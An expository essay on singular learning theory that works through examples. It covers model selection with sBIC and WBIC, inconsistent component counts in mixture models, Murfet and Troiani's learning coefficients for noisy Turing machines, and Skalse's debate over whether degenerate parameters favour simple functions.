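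They simulated 10×15 matrices of rank 5 whose nonzero singular values ran from 1.2 down to 0.4. With 300 examples, the ordinary BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of 200 simulations, while sBIC chose rank 5 in the vast majority. The difference comes from the coefficients of log n in their penalties. The BIC penalty is 42 log n for rank 4 and 50 log n for rank 5, so the fifth component must improve the fit by 8 log n, or 46 nats. With a singular value of 0.4, it contributes about 0.4²/2 × 300 = 24 nats, plus some more from fitting noise. sBIC also takes into account that the rank-5 model's coefficient would be only 45 if the true rank were 4, so rank 5 overtakes rank 4 once its better fit is worth slightly more than 3 log n, or 17 nats.

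With 1,000 examples, the two criteria did almost equally well, making two errors each. WBIC's choices were more variable, though Drton and Plummer used default priors and think tuning would improve it. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) found that WBIC generally works adequately with informative priors but can systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, especially in small samples. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) traced the bias to a term that stays constant as n grows, and reduced the bias by subtracting that term.

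The main practical objection to sBIC, which Robert and Rousseau (2016) raise in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, is that it requires learning coefficients that have already been calculated, which limits the problems it can handle. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) proposes another criterion intended to improve on both WBIC and sBIC. In one reduced-rank example, it estimated a learning coefficient of 6.33, compared with the exact value of 6.

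Drton and Plummer also prove that sBIC selects the smallest true model with probability approaching one. The proof requires that the likelihoods of false models shrink exponentially fast relative to those of true models, that the likelihood ratios between true models stay bounded, and that larger true models have larger penalties. The penalties don't have to be learning coefficients, and the ordinary BIC also selects the smallest true model in many singular problems. Recovering the right rank from a large sample is therefore weak evidence that degeneracy explains the selection. Learning coefficients matter for getting the posterior odds right, and in these simulations they also led to the correct rank at smaller sample sizes.

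Degeneracy can make the true structure harder to find, because it reduces the penalty on redundant parts. Watanabe describes this as weaker consistency in model selection. He recommends Jeffreys' prior, which cancels the advantage of the singularities, when the main goal is to find a true model of finite size.

### One component or two

In a mixture model, each observation comes from one of several components, such as bell curves with different centres. Kariya and Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity*, study a mixture in which one component is fixed at 0:

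(1 − a)·N(0, 1) + a·N(b, 1)

Here N(b, 1) is a normal distribution with mean b and variance 1, and a is the weight of the movable component. We compare this mixture with the single component N(b, 1), whose mean is also free. Suppose both priors are positive and smooth on bounded ranges.

In the first case, the true distribution is N(b₀, 1) with b₀ ≠ 0. The single-component model has one parameter to match, so λ = 1/2. The mixture matches the truth only when a = 1 and b = b₀, and a small error in either raises K quadratically, so λ = 1. The marginal likelihood therefore favours the single component by a factor that grows as √n.

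Now suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1). The single-component model still has λ = 1/2. The mixture's best parameters (a = 0 or b = 0) form a cross, as in the product model, so it has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The two models have the same λ, but the mixture's higher multiplicity gives it an advantage that grows as log log n, so Bayesian model selection favours the mixture even though one of its components is redundant.

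The table below gives approximate odds, ignoring sampling noise, for a uniform prior with a between 0 and 1 and b between −2 and 2.

| Examples | Truth N(1, 1): odds for the single component | Truth N(0, 1): odds for the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 21 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 68 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 680 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |

Bayesian evidence does not always favour the true structure. In this counterexample, the true distribution has one component and both models contain it, but more data strengthen the evidence for the two-component mixture. The evidence favours the mixture only because more of its prior probability lies on parameters that nearly match the true distribution.

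The counterexample is also narrow. It requires b₀ to be zero, or too close to zero to distinguish from it using the data, which at 1,000 examples means well within 0.03. Under any continuous prior, the probability that b₀ is exactly zero is zero. The evidence favours the wrong number of components only if the candidates exclude the simplest correct model, N(0, 1) with no free parameters. When that model is included, the evidence favours it over the mixture by about 12 to 1 at 1,000 examples. Kariya and Watanabe make this comparison in their hypothesis test.

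The anomaly disappears when both means are free. When the two means are nearly equal, shifting their weighted average by u changes the predictions to first order, while moving them apart by v with that average fixed changes only the variance, to second order. K then behaves like u² + v⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A single component has λ = 1/2, so Bayesian model selection favours it by a factor of order n^(1/4), or about 5.6 at 1,000 examples if we ignore constants.

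Drton and Plummer checked the value 3/4 by simulation. They calculated the marginal likelihood of this mixture for 200 datasets at each of several sizes between 50 and 100, using ten million prior draws per dataset. Twice the average log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the truth, should fall by 2λ for each unit of log n. The slope was −2.98 for data from two well-separated components (predicted −3) and −1.62 for data from a single component (predicted −1.5). The theory therefore predicted the slopes well even at these small sample sizes, and the same model received a lighter penalty when one of its components was redundant.

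### Surplus components that empty or merge

A statistician can also fit a single mixture with too many components and examine what happens to the extra ones in the posterior. A surplus component can either empty, with its weight near zero, or merge with a real component by moving to the same place and taking some of its weight. Both outcomes give the right predictions, but only emptying leaves the true number of components in use.

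The outcome depends on the prior for the weights. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to the product of the weights, each raised to the power α − 1. When α = 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely, and smaller values of α favour weights near zero.

We can compare the two outcomes by their learning coefficients. Suppose each component has D parameters, such as D = 1 for a mean alone. For an empty component, K grows as the square of its weight, and the prior density scales as the weight to the power α − 1. Together these add α/2 to λ. For a merged component, separating it from the component it duplicates changes the predictions only to second order, so each of its D parameters adds 1/4, for a total of D/4. The posterior favours the smaller addition, so surplus components should empty when α < D/2 and merge when α > D/2.

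Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen proved in 2011 that, under fairly general conditions, the total weight of the extra components goes to zero when D is greater than 2α (*Model Selection for Mixture Models*, 2018). They have no definite result when α equals D/2, but *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) reports their conjecture that the posterior then has no stable limit.

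*A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) illustrates the theorem with 1,000 observations from a single normal distribution and a two-component model. The components differ only in their means, so the threshold is 1/2. One run of the sampler uses α = 1, which should divide the observations between two merged components, and the other uses α = 0.1, which should put nearly all of them in one. Both runs start from the wrong arrangement and reach the predicted one after a few iterations.

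This is internal model selection with a known truth, and the free energy identifies the arrangement that the posterior favours. But changing the prior reverses the result on the same data. Counting the components in use gives the right number with α = 0.1 and one too many with α = 1.

A small α is a problem when we compare separate models instead, because an empty component then adds almost nothing to the free energy. With α = 0.1, it adds 0.05 log n, so at 1,000 examples the odds favour the model without it by only about 1.4 to 1. Drton and Plummer therefore recommend larger values of α for choosing the number of components.

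They tested this on latent class models, which are mixtures for yes-or-no answers to a set of questions. With eight questions, each class has eight probabilities, so D = 8 and the threshold is α = 4. They simulated data from four equally large classes and used upper bounds on the learning coefficients because the exact values are unknown. The table shows how many of 100 datasets led to the correct number of classes.

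| Criterion | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BIC | 3 | 53 | 98 |
| sBIC, α = 5 | 68 | 97 | 99 |
| sBIC, α = 4 | 85 | 96 | 96 |
| sBIC, α = 3 | 61 | 62 | 78 |

BIC erred only by choosing too few classes, while sBIC with α = 3 erred mostly by choosing too many. With α = 1, the uniform prior that many people would consider neutral, sBIC almost always chose six classes, the maximum allowed. With this prior, an extra class adds at most ½ log n to the penalty, about 3 nats at 500 examples, even though it has nine parameters that can fit noise.

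### Mixtures with no fixed number of components

Instead of choosing a number of components, many statisticians use a Dirichlet process mixture, which has infinitely many. Only finitely many of them generate any given dataset, and users often take the number of clusters in the data as an estimate of the number of subpopulations. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that this estimate can be wrong even when the data come from one standard normal distribution and the model's components have the correct shape and variance. In that case, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to zero as the data accumulate.

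We can see why by building the clusters one observation at a time. In the simplest version of the prior, the first observation starts a cluster, and after i observations the next one starts a new cluster with probability 1/(i + 1). Otherwise it joins an existing cluster, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. All n observations end up together with probability

1/2 × 2/3 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n

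The probability that exactly t of the n observations form a second cluster is about 1/t times the probability that all n form a single cluster, provided that t is much smaller than n. Each particular split has a low probability, but there are many ways to choose the t observations, which nearly makes up for it.

The data do not correct this. Moving t observations into their own cluster multiplies the likelihood by a factor that depends on which observations are moved. Averaged over all choices of t observations, this factor approaches 1, because the average ratio of any probability density to the true one is 1. The posterior odds of two clusters against one are therefore at least roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that gains relevant terms as n grows and has no upper limit.

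Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extend the result to a larger family of priors and to most common component shapes. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) explains that Miller and Harrison's general theorem needs one condition that involves only the prior on ways of dividing up the data, and another that involves the data's distribution and the likelihood of a single cluster.

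This failure is largely due to the prior, which assumes infinitely many components when the true distribution has one. The posterior can still estimate the density well. Miller and Harrison later recommended a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. Agostino Nobile had proved in 1994 that the posterior for such a model concentrates on the true number, but his theorem assumes that the components have exactly the right shape.

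### Components of slightly the wrong shape

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) examines what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose the data come from three slightly skewed subpopulations and we fit a mixture of normal distributions. Cai and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of any finite number of components, including three, goes to zero as the sample grows. The inferred number keeps growing, however small the error in the assumed shape of the subpopulations.

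Cai and colleagues first show that the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the truth, because mixtures of enough normal curves can approximate it as closely as we like. They then show that for any fixed k, mixtures of at most k normal curves cannot come arbitrarily close, so the posterior probability of each k goes to zero as the data accumulate. This second step needs technical conditions on the component family, which they verify for normal distributions with unknown means and variances.

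The free energy formula indicates how quickly this happens. An extra normal component in one dimension has three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight), so it adds a penalty of about 1.5 log n. If the component corrects a skew and improves the fit by 0.001 nats per example, the improvement outweighs the penalty at about 14,000 examples. For a further component that improves the fit by only 0.0001 nats per example, this takes about 180,000. Each new component improves the predictions, but none of them corresponds to a new subpopulation.

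When Cai and colleagues fitted normal mixtures to gene-expression data from mouse brain cells and from lung tissue, the posterior appeared to concentrate on a particular number of components at each sample size, but that number rose as they included more observations. They warn that published estimates may have depended strongly on how much data the researchers had. Setting a maximum number of components doesn't help much, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum.

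This failure is more relevant to real applications than the mixture with a component fixed at 0, because it occurs for almost any true distribution rather than only a special one. Real subpopulations rarely have exactly the shape that a model assumes. The preference for the wrong number of components comes from the loss, which dominates the free energy at large n, so no penalty proportional to log n can prevent it.

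Some proposed remedies discourage components that lie close together. *Repulsive Mixtures* (2012) uses a prior that gives low density to such arrangements, because redundant components otherwise make both the clustering and the number of clusters uncertain. This should delay extra components that only correct a shape, but it is unlikely to prevent them permanently, because Cai and colleagues' theorem covers any fixed prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, and the evidence for a better fit grows in proportion to the sample size n.

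In 2019, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed limiting how much evidence the data can provide. Their coarsened posterior is the distribution of the parameters given that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data. A convenient approximation is to raise the likelihood to the power c/(c + n), where n is the number of observations and c is a constant that the analyst chooses. The result, called a power posterior, never gives the data more weight than c observations would have, however large n becomes.

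With c = 1,000, the component that gains 0.001 nats per example can contribute at most 1 nat, which is less than the penalty of about 10 nats for adding it. A real subpopulation that improves the fit by 0.05 nats per example can contribute up to 50 nats, well above the penalty. But a real subpopulation that improves the fit by only 0.001 nats per example would also be excluded. Its likelihood gain is the same as that of the first component, so the analyst needs outside knowledge of how far the assumed shapes may be wrong to choose c.

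## Turing machines that compute the same function in different ways

The number of components in a mixture is a coarse kind of structure. Murfet and Troiani study a finer kind, the rules a program follows to reach its answers. Their programs are Turing machines, which are simple enough to analyse by hand.

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of symbol and state, a rule specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays still.

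The main example is detectA, the task of accepting a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The scanning and counting programs solved this same task. The table shows two machines that solve it. Both start in the reject state with the head over the first letter.

| Symbol, state | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank, accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
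| A, reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A, accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B, reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
| B, accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

The first machine moves right past any Bs and stops at the first A. The second erases every letter it reads, and once it has found an A it moves left over blank squares. Clift and colleagues found the second machine, which few programmers would write, by sampling from a posterior over machines.

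### From exact codes to noisy codes

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine. It reads the other machine's rules from a description tape and applies them to an input on a second tape. For detectA, the description tape lists six rules with five entries each. The first two entries give the symbol and state the rule applies to, and the other three give the new symbol, the new state and the direction.

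Murfet and Troiani replace each of these last three entries with a probability distribution over its possible values. When the universal machine looks up an entry, it draws a value from that distribution, so it sometimes misreads the rule. Each rule has five possible misreadings (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions), which makes 30 in total. Their probabilities are the coordinates of a continuous, 30-dimensional space of noisy codes. An exact machine lies at a corner of this space, where all the probabilities are zero.

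The details of the simulation matter for what follows. In each simulated step, the universal machine compares the current symbol and state with each rule in turn. If they match, it notes down the rule's instructions, overwriting any that it noted earlier. If no rule matches, the simulated machine's state stays the same. (With six rules, the universal machine needs 65 of its own steps for one simulated step.)

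The universal machine also draws a fresh sample every time it needs an entry, even one it has used before. In the second simulated step, it compares the current state with six rules. For each comparison, it recomputes the current state from the first step, and each time it may misread the rule that produced that state. One comparison can therefore use the wrong state while the other five use the right one.

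This sampling scheme comes from linear logic, a system that keeps track of how many times a proof uses each assumption. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that one could define the same model without linear logic, by listing every path from an entry on the description tape to the output, and that another universal machine or encoding could give a different geometry.

We can now infer a code from examples, which are input strings paired with their correct answers. The model's prediction for a string is the distribution of the final state after a noisy code has run for a fixed number of steps, t. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over noisy codes. To avoid probabilities of exactly zero, Murfet and Troiani mix a small fraction μ of random guessing into both the true answers and the model's predictions. They credit this technique to Thomas Waring's 2021 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne,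 *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*.

As with the scanning and counting programs, all machines that answer every input correctly have the same likelihood, so only the nearby noisy codes can distinguish them. Murfet and Troiani regard the exact machines as the real candidate explanations. They justify including the noise by arguing that no execution of a program can completely rule out read errors.

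Clift and colleagues point out that the set of minima, all of them perfect solutions, typically extends beyond the exact machines into the continuous space. One reason, seen in detectA, is that noise in a rule the machine never uses does not change its answers.

### Counting harmful misreadings

An error syndrome lists every read that went wrong during a run, and how. Its weight is the number of errors. For each possible misreading i and input x, the influence function g_i(x) counts the syndromes that contain a single error of type i and change the output from right to wrong.

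When the first machine runs for two steps on the input BB, the universal machine can misread the new state in the "B, reject" rule as "accept" at eight points in the calculation, but only two of these errors change the result. If it misreads the rule while applying it in the second step, the machine accepts. If it misreads the rule while recomputing the first step for the comparison with the "B, accept" rule, that rule appears to match, and its instruction to accept replaces the correct instruction to reject. The influence function is therefore 2 on BB.

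For small error probabilities w_i, the probability of a wrong output on x is approximately the sum of g_i(x)·w_i. Murfet and Troiani define the polynomial H as the average over inputs of the square of this probability:

H(w) = E_x[P(wrong output on x)²]

Near an exact solution, the KL divergence K lies between two positive constant multiples of H, so K and H have the same learning coefficient. H is easier to work with because it is a polynomial. Its second derivatives at an exact machine form the Hessian matrix, with entries

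∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = 2·E_x[g_i(x)·g_j(x)]

This matrix is invertible only if no influence function is a weighted sum of the others, which means each possible misreading must affect the outputs in its own way. If one misreading has no effect, or the effects of several can cancel, then H is flat to second order in some direction and the machine is a degenerate point. Murfet and Troiani expect most machines to be highly degenerate.

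The Hessian also reflects how a program divides up its work. Suppose a machine first sorts its inputs into two groups and then handles each group with separate rules. An error in one group's rules cannot affect an input in the other group. If two errors are in different sets of rules, then on any given input at least one of their influence functions is zero. The Hessian entries for such pairs of errors therefore form blocks of zeros.

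The geometry clearly reflects the program's structure here, but this does not imply a preference for separate rules. A matrix made of two invertible blocks is invertible, so a program with separate control paths can still have the highest possible learning coefficient, which is half the number of parameters.

### The geometry of detectA

Murfet and Troiani calculate the full Hessian for the first machine. They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, each with probability 1/6. Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never change an answer if they occur only once. The table shows the influence functions of the other six.

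| Rule | Misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | enter accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | enter reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, accept | enter reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | enter accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | move left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the harmless misreadings concern situations that never arise. For instance, the head never starts over a blank square, so it doesn't matter which symbol the machine would write there in the first step. Others are harmless because the machine moves away from the square where it made the error. After reading a B, for example, it moves right, so writing the wrong symbol doesn't affect the second step.

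The third row of the table does not overlap with any other row, because the "A, accept" rule matters only for inputs that begin with A, and the other five misreadings matter only for inputs that begin with B. The Hessian therefore separates into two blocks, as it would for a program with two control paths.

Three of the rows are multiples of each other. Staying put after a B has exactly twice the effect of misreading the new state in the "A, reject" rule, and moving left has the same effect as that misreading. This gives two more flat directions. For example, raising the probability of staying put by a small amount and lowering the probability of the misreading by twice as much leaves the outputs unchanged to first order.

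H curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions, so its Hessian has rank 4. The four curvatures are about 0.25, 1, 1.24 and 2.84, and the curvature of 1 belongs to the "A, accept" rule. Since H and K have the same flat directions to second order, the Hessian of the loss also has rank 4.

However, these two extra flat directions do not increase the volume of nearly correct codes. The probability of the state error is already zero at the exact machine and cannot go lower, so both directions point outside the space of noisy codes. Murfet and Troiani note this but still find the directions informative, because the directions show that different parts of the program can compensate for each other.

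### Error correction and a bound on the learning coefficient

A program that tolerates misreadings should have more good codes around it. Murfet and Troiani make this precise for programs that correct their own errors. They first choose which misreadings to allow, and hold the probabilities of all others at zero. Let d_J be the number of allowed misreadings, and suppose that no combination of C or fewer errors of these kinds ever changes an output. Then the learning coefficient of the restricted model satisfies

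λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1))

If every allowed misreading has probability at most r, then a wrong output, which needs at least C + 1 errors, has probability at most a constant times r^(C+1). H squares this probability, so K is at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)). The codes whose misreading probabilities are all at most r fill a cube of volume r^(d_J). If we set the tolerance ε equal to r^(2(C+1)), this volume is ε^(d_J/(2(C+1))). The total volume of codes within the tolerance is at least of this order, so λ_J is at most d_J/(2(C+1)).

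For the first detectA machine, we can allow the 24 misreadings that are harmless when they occur once. Then C = 1, and the bound is 24/4 = 6. A regular model with 24 parameters would have a coefficient of 12. C cannot be 2, because some pairs of these errors change the output. On the input A, for instance, the universal machine could misread the "A, reject" rule as writing a B, and then misread the "B, accept" rule as rejecting.

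The bound is informative only if the errors are restricted to a chosen set. If the universal machine can misread any new state, an error in the last step can always change the answer, because no later step can repair it. No machine can then tolerate a single error at every possible position, and the bound reduces to an uninformative d/2. The paper's introduction, in a document dated April 2025, states more generally that run-time error correction leads to upper bounds on the learning coefficient. The September 2026 text proves the bound only for a chosen set of errors and makes no claim about the full space.

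The bound also doesn't show that adding error correction to a program lowers its coefficient, because the correction mechanism needs code, which adds parameters. If it doubles the number of parameters and raises C from 0 to 1, the bound stays the same. Murfet and Troiani say it is an open question whether error correction can lower the coefficient overall. They think simple majority voting could help if the voting mechanism never failed, but the hard case is when the universal machine can misread the voting code too.

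### Which machine does the posterior prefer?

Murfet and Troiani compare the two detectA machines in only one direction, the misreading of the new state in the "A, reject" rule. In both machines, this misreading changes the output only on the input BA, the curvature is 1/3, and the learning coefficient of the one-parameter restricted model is 1/2. This comparison gives no reason for the posterior to prefer either machine. Murfet and Troiani do not calculate the full learning coefficient of either one.

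With only two steps and six inputs, we can work out the full coefficients by hand from the machines' rules. The coordinates are all probabilities, so the probability of a wrong output is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each harmful syndrome, and these terms cannot cancel. Near an exact machine, each term is roughly the product of the probabilities of the errors in that syndrome. For K to be below ε, every product must be below about √ε.

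A misreading that is harmful when it occurs once must therefore have a probability below about √ε, which adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ. If two misreadings are harmful only together, keeping the probability of one of them that small is enough, so the pair adds 1/2 in total. If a misreading is harmful only when it occurs in two separate reads, the square of its probability must be below about √ε, which adds 1/4. λ is the smallest total that can be reached while keeping the probability of every harmful combination below about √ε.

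In the first machine, the six misreadings in the table above add 3. Every other harmful combination includes a misreading of the new state in the "blank, accept" rule or the "B, accept" rule. Keeping those two misreadings rare adds 1, and no cheaper choice deals with all the combinations. The total is λ = 4, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters. (On the restricted space of 24 misreadings, the exact coefficient is 1, so the bound of 6 was loose.)

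The second machine also has six misreadings that are harmful on their own, the same as the first machine's except that the critical accepting rule is now the one for a blank. The remaining combinations again add 1 to λ, so this machine also has λ = 4. But we can now deal with these combinations either by keeping state errors rare in the two accepting rules for A and B, or by keeping direction errors rare in the "A, reject" rule. Both options add the same amount to λ, which raises the multiplicity m from 1 to 2. This shifts the odds towards the second machine, but only in proportion to log n.

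For these inputs and this running time, the posterior does not strongly favour either the machine a person would write or the stranger one that a sampler found. In the long run, it slightly favours the stranger one.

Suppose we change the first machine so that its "blank, accept" and "B, accept" rules send it back to the reject state. The machine never uses either rule, because after finding an A it stays on that square. The altered machine therefore goes through the same steps as the original on every string, however long it runs.

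It is less tolerant of misreadings, though. If the universal machine misreads the "A, reject" rule as writing a B, that single error makes the "B, accept" rule apply, and the machine rejects. Misreading it as moving right has the same effect on the input AB. Together, these two misreadings add 1 to λ. Misreading the rule as writing a blank or moving left does harm only if it happens in two separate reads, so these add 1/4 each. With the original six critical misreadings, the total is 4.5.

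| Machine | Misreadings harmful on their own | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| First, with two unused rules altered | 8 | 4.5 | 1 |

The odds for the original machine over the altered one grow as √n, so a hundred times as much data makes them ten times larger. This confirms that the posterior can distinguish between two programs with identical outputs. The two machines also have identical runs, and differ only in what they would do after an error.

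This is harder to call a preference for simplicity, because both machines have six rules, take the same steps and use the same amount of tape. The posterior favours the machine whose unused rules happen to guard against errors. As with the scanning and counting programs, this preference does not depend on which machine produced the data.

The results depend on the two-step limit. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge their fixed running time as a limitation, because a misreading can prevent a machine from ever halting even if the exact machine would halt quickly. A longer run leaves more chances for errors to do damage and for later steps to repair it, so the coefficients could change.

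### Program length and the sampling experiment

Clift and colleagues had earlier linked the learning coefficient λ to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The two are connected because, when all the candidates have description tapes of the same size, a program that needs only part of its tape leaves the other entries free to vary, and these entries add nothing to λ. Waring's thesis also discusses this connection.

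In the two-step detectA problem, 16 of the 30 misreadings cannot affect the final state, even in combination with other misreadings. They concern the symbols and directions in rules that the machine can apply only in the second step, after which the universal machine uses neither. All three machines above have these 16 harmless misreadings, so they do not account for any difference between the machines. Unused code can explain why a short program has a lower coefficient than a long one, but the altered machine shows that two programs of equal length can also have different coefficients.

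Clift and colleagues approximated the posterior for two tasks, detectA and parityCheck, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution by taking many small random steps. They then estimated the learning coefficients from the samples using theorems by Watanabe.

They conclude that a sampler of this kind will, with high probability, find a solution of low complexity if it finds one at all. Complexity here is the learning coefficient, so the claim follows closely from the free energy formula, and the solution may not look simple to a person. The second detectA machine came from this work, and its coefficient is no higher than that of the natural solution, at least for two steps. One machine from a sampler cannot show how often the posterior favours such solutions, and both tasks are tiny.

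### How much data the comparison needs

Murfet and Troiani warn that the learning coefficient is only a starting point, and they expect some of the smaller terms in the free energy to matter for programs. For example, the two detectA machines have the same learning coefficient, so any preference between them depends on the multiplicity and the constants. At ordinary sample sizes, log n changes so slowly that the constants could easily outweigh it.

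The smoothing fraction μ also affects how many examples are needed before the formula applies. K is proportional to the square of the error probability only when that probability is well below μ. Above μ, K is roughly proportional to the error probability itself. The posterior reaches the range where K is quadratic only after about 1/μ examples, or about a million if μ is one in a million. Until then, the free energy grows as if the three machines' coefficients were doubled, to 8, 8 and 9. The first two machines remain tied throughout, while the odds against the altered machine grow in proportion to n at first and to √n later.

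Murfet and Troiani also note that a wrong machine with a small learning coefficient may dominate the posterior for small to moderate n, which is the trade-off between loss and degeneracy described earlier. Suppose a machine is wrong on one input that occurs once in a thousand examples, and μ is 0.01. Its average loss is about 0.0052 nats higher than a correct machine's. If its learning coefficient is 1 lower, it has the lower free energy on average until about 1,400 examples, ignoring constants. By then, the sample will usually have included that input once or twice.

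## Arguments over whether the simpler structure is the true one

The free energy theorem implies that, with enough data, the posterior favours the more degenerate of two regions that make the same predictions. To conclude that the favoured structure is the true one, we must also assume that most processes that would generate such data have the more degenerate structure.

The six-parameter model from earlier shows what happens without it. After 1,000 examples, the posterior odds for the region with the smaller learning coefficient are about 1.6 million to 1. Suppose three quarters of the real processes that produce data like these have the structure of that region. The preference is then correct in 75% of cases, even as more examples increase the odds.

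The odds would be right if the true parameter were drawn at random from the statistician's prior. Posterior probabilities would then be calibrated, meaning that statements with a posterior probability of 0.9 would be true 90% of the time. A degenerate region contains more of the parameters that nearly match the data, so more of the draws would come from it. Assuming such a draw is reasonable if someone generated the process by choosing parameters at random, but most priors over the parameters of a statistical model don't describe anything that happened.

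### Prior, parametrisation and encoding

The preference between implementations that predict alike comes entirely from their neighbours, and the prior and the parametrisation determine what those neighbours are.

A change of parametrisation leaves λ unchanged if it is smooth in both directions. For example, if K = w² with w uniform between −1 and 1, then λ = 1/2. We could describe the same model with a new parameter u, where w = (u + u³)/2. Near zero, w is about u/2, so K is about u²/4 and λ is still 1/2.

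Let w = u³, and put the uniform prior on u rather than w. Each value of w still corresponds to exactly one value of u, and the model can express exactly the same distributions. But K is now u⁶, so λ = 1/6, and the share of the prior with K below 0.001 rises from 3% to 32%. If we had carried the original prior over to u, its density would have been proportional to u², and λ would have stayed at 1/2. A uniform prior on u is equivalent to a prior on w whose density is infinite at zero.

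Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes the learning coefficient as a function of the true distribution, the prior, and the map from parameters to distributions. A statistician can reverse a structural preference by changing the map. In the earlier model y = a·b²·x + noise, the posterior favours cutting the connection at b. In y = a²·b·x + noise, it favours cutting at a, even though both versions express the same functions and are fitted to the same data.

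Murfet and Troiani accept a similar dependence on the universal machine that runs a program. Their example is a universal machine with a built-in lookup table. When it recognises a certain part of a program, it returns the answer from the table instead of computing it. Any structure in the skipped part then does not affect the geometry. They conclude that a program's internal structure is a property of the whole system that executes its rules, not of the list of rules alone.

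They compare this with Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most a constant when one universal machine replaces another. Some features of the geometry may be similarly stable, but they know of no theory that shows this and are unsure what such a theorem could state. They also think other encodings might be just as natural as theirs, and claim only to have constructed one structure-preserving map from programs to singularities.

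Their best reply is that the choice of embedding is far from arbitrary. There are many ways to embed programs in a continuous space, and in most of them a small change in the parameters has no precise connection to how the program runs. Unused code would still produce flat directions in those embeddings, so λ might still track program length, but little else could be learned from the geometry. In their construction, each coefficient in the expansion of H counts patterns of read errors that change the output. Each coefficient also has a meaning in linear logic, where it comes from the derivative of a proof.

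This is a good defence of the claim that the posterior can respond to structure. That claim only requires an encoding that preserves structure, and theirs does. But the defence doesn't supply the missing premise, because a faithful encoding of two programs gives no information about which one produced the data.

### Skalse's polynomial

Joar Skalse, who had worked on why neural networks generalise, raised a related objection in 2023, denying that degenerate parameters have to give simple functions. Networks usually perform well on new data, even though they often have enough parameters to fit random labels. Some accounts of singular learning theory suggested that this happens because the posterior favours degenerate parameters, which give simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

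His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess the constant 1. Skalse argued that the model in his example is biased towards x⁴, because many parameters can vary without changing that function. If θ₂ is zero, for instance, θ₃ can take any value. He concluded that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient.

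The rules for sums and products instead give λ = 5/2 for all five functions, provided the inputs take at least five different values. K then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether it should be 1 or 0. A coefficient that should be 0 adds 1/2 however many parameters are multiplied to produce it, because only one of them has to be zero. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 if the truth is x⁴ and 7 if it is the constant. With the single input x = 1, the data constrain only the sum of the coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every solution.

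Skalse's conclusion about this model's bias still holds, for a simpler reason. The bias comes from the prior probability of each function, before there are enough data for λ to matter. If each parameter is uniform between −2 and 2, a product of five such numbers is often close to zero and seldom close to 1. The functions whose coefficients all lie within 0.1 of those of x⁴ together have about 17 times as much prior probability as those equally close to the constant 1, and one observation at (1, 1) barely changes this ratio.

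A small change gives an example in which λ differs too. In the model f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂⁵, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6 if the truth is x⁴ and 1 if the truth is the constant function 1. x⁴ is now the simpler function as measured by λ. If we move the fifth power from θ₂ to θ₁, the constant becomes the simpler function.

Skalse therefore distinguished avoiding overfitting, in the sense that a learner's predictions improve quickly relative to its own prior, from favouring the kinds of functions that occur in the world. He thought that singular learning theory explains only how learners avoid overfitting, and that without an assumption about the world, one can infer little from this about performance on real problems.

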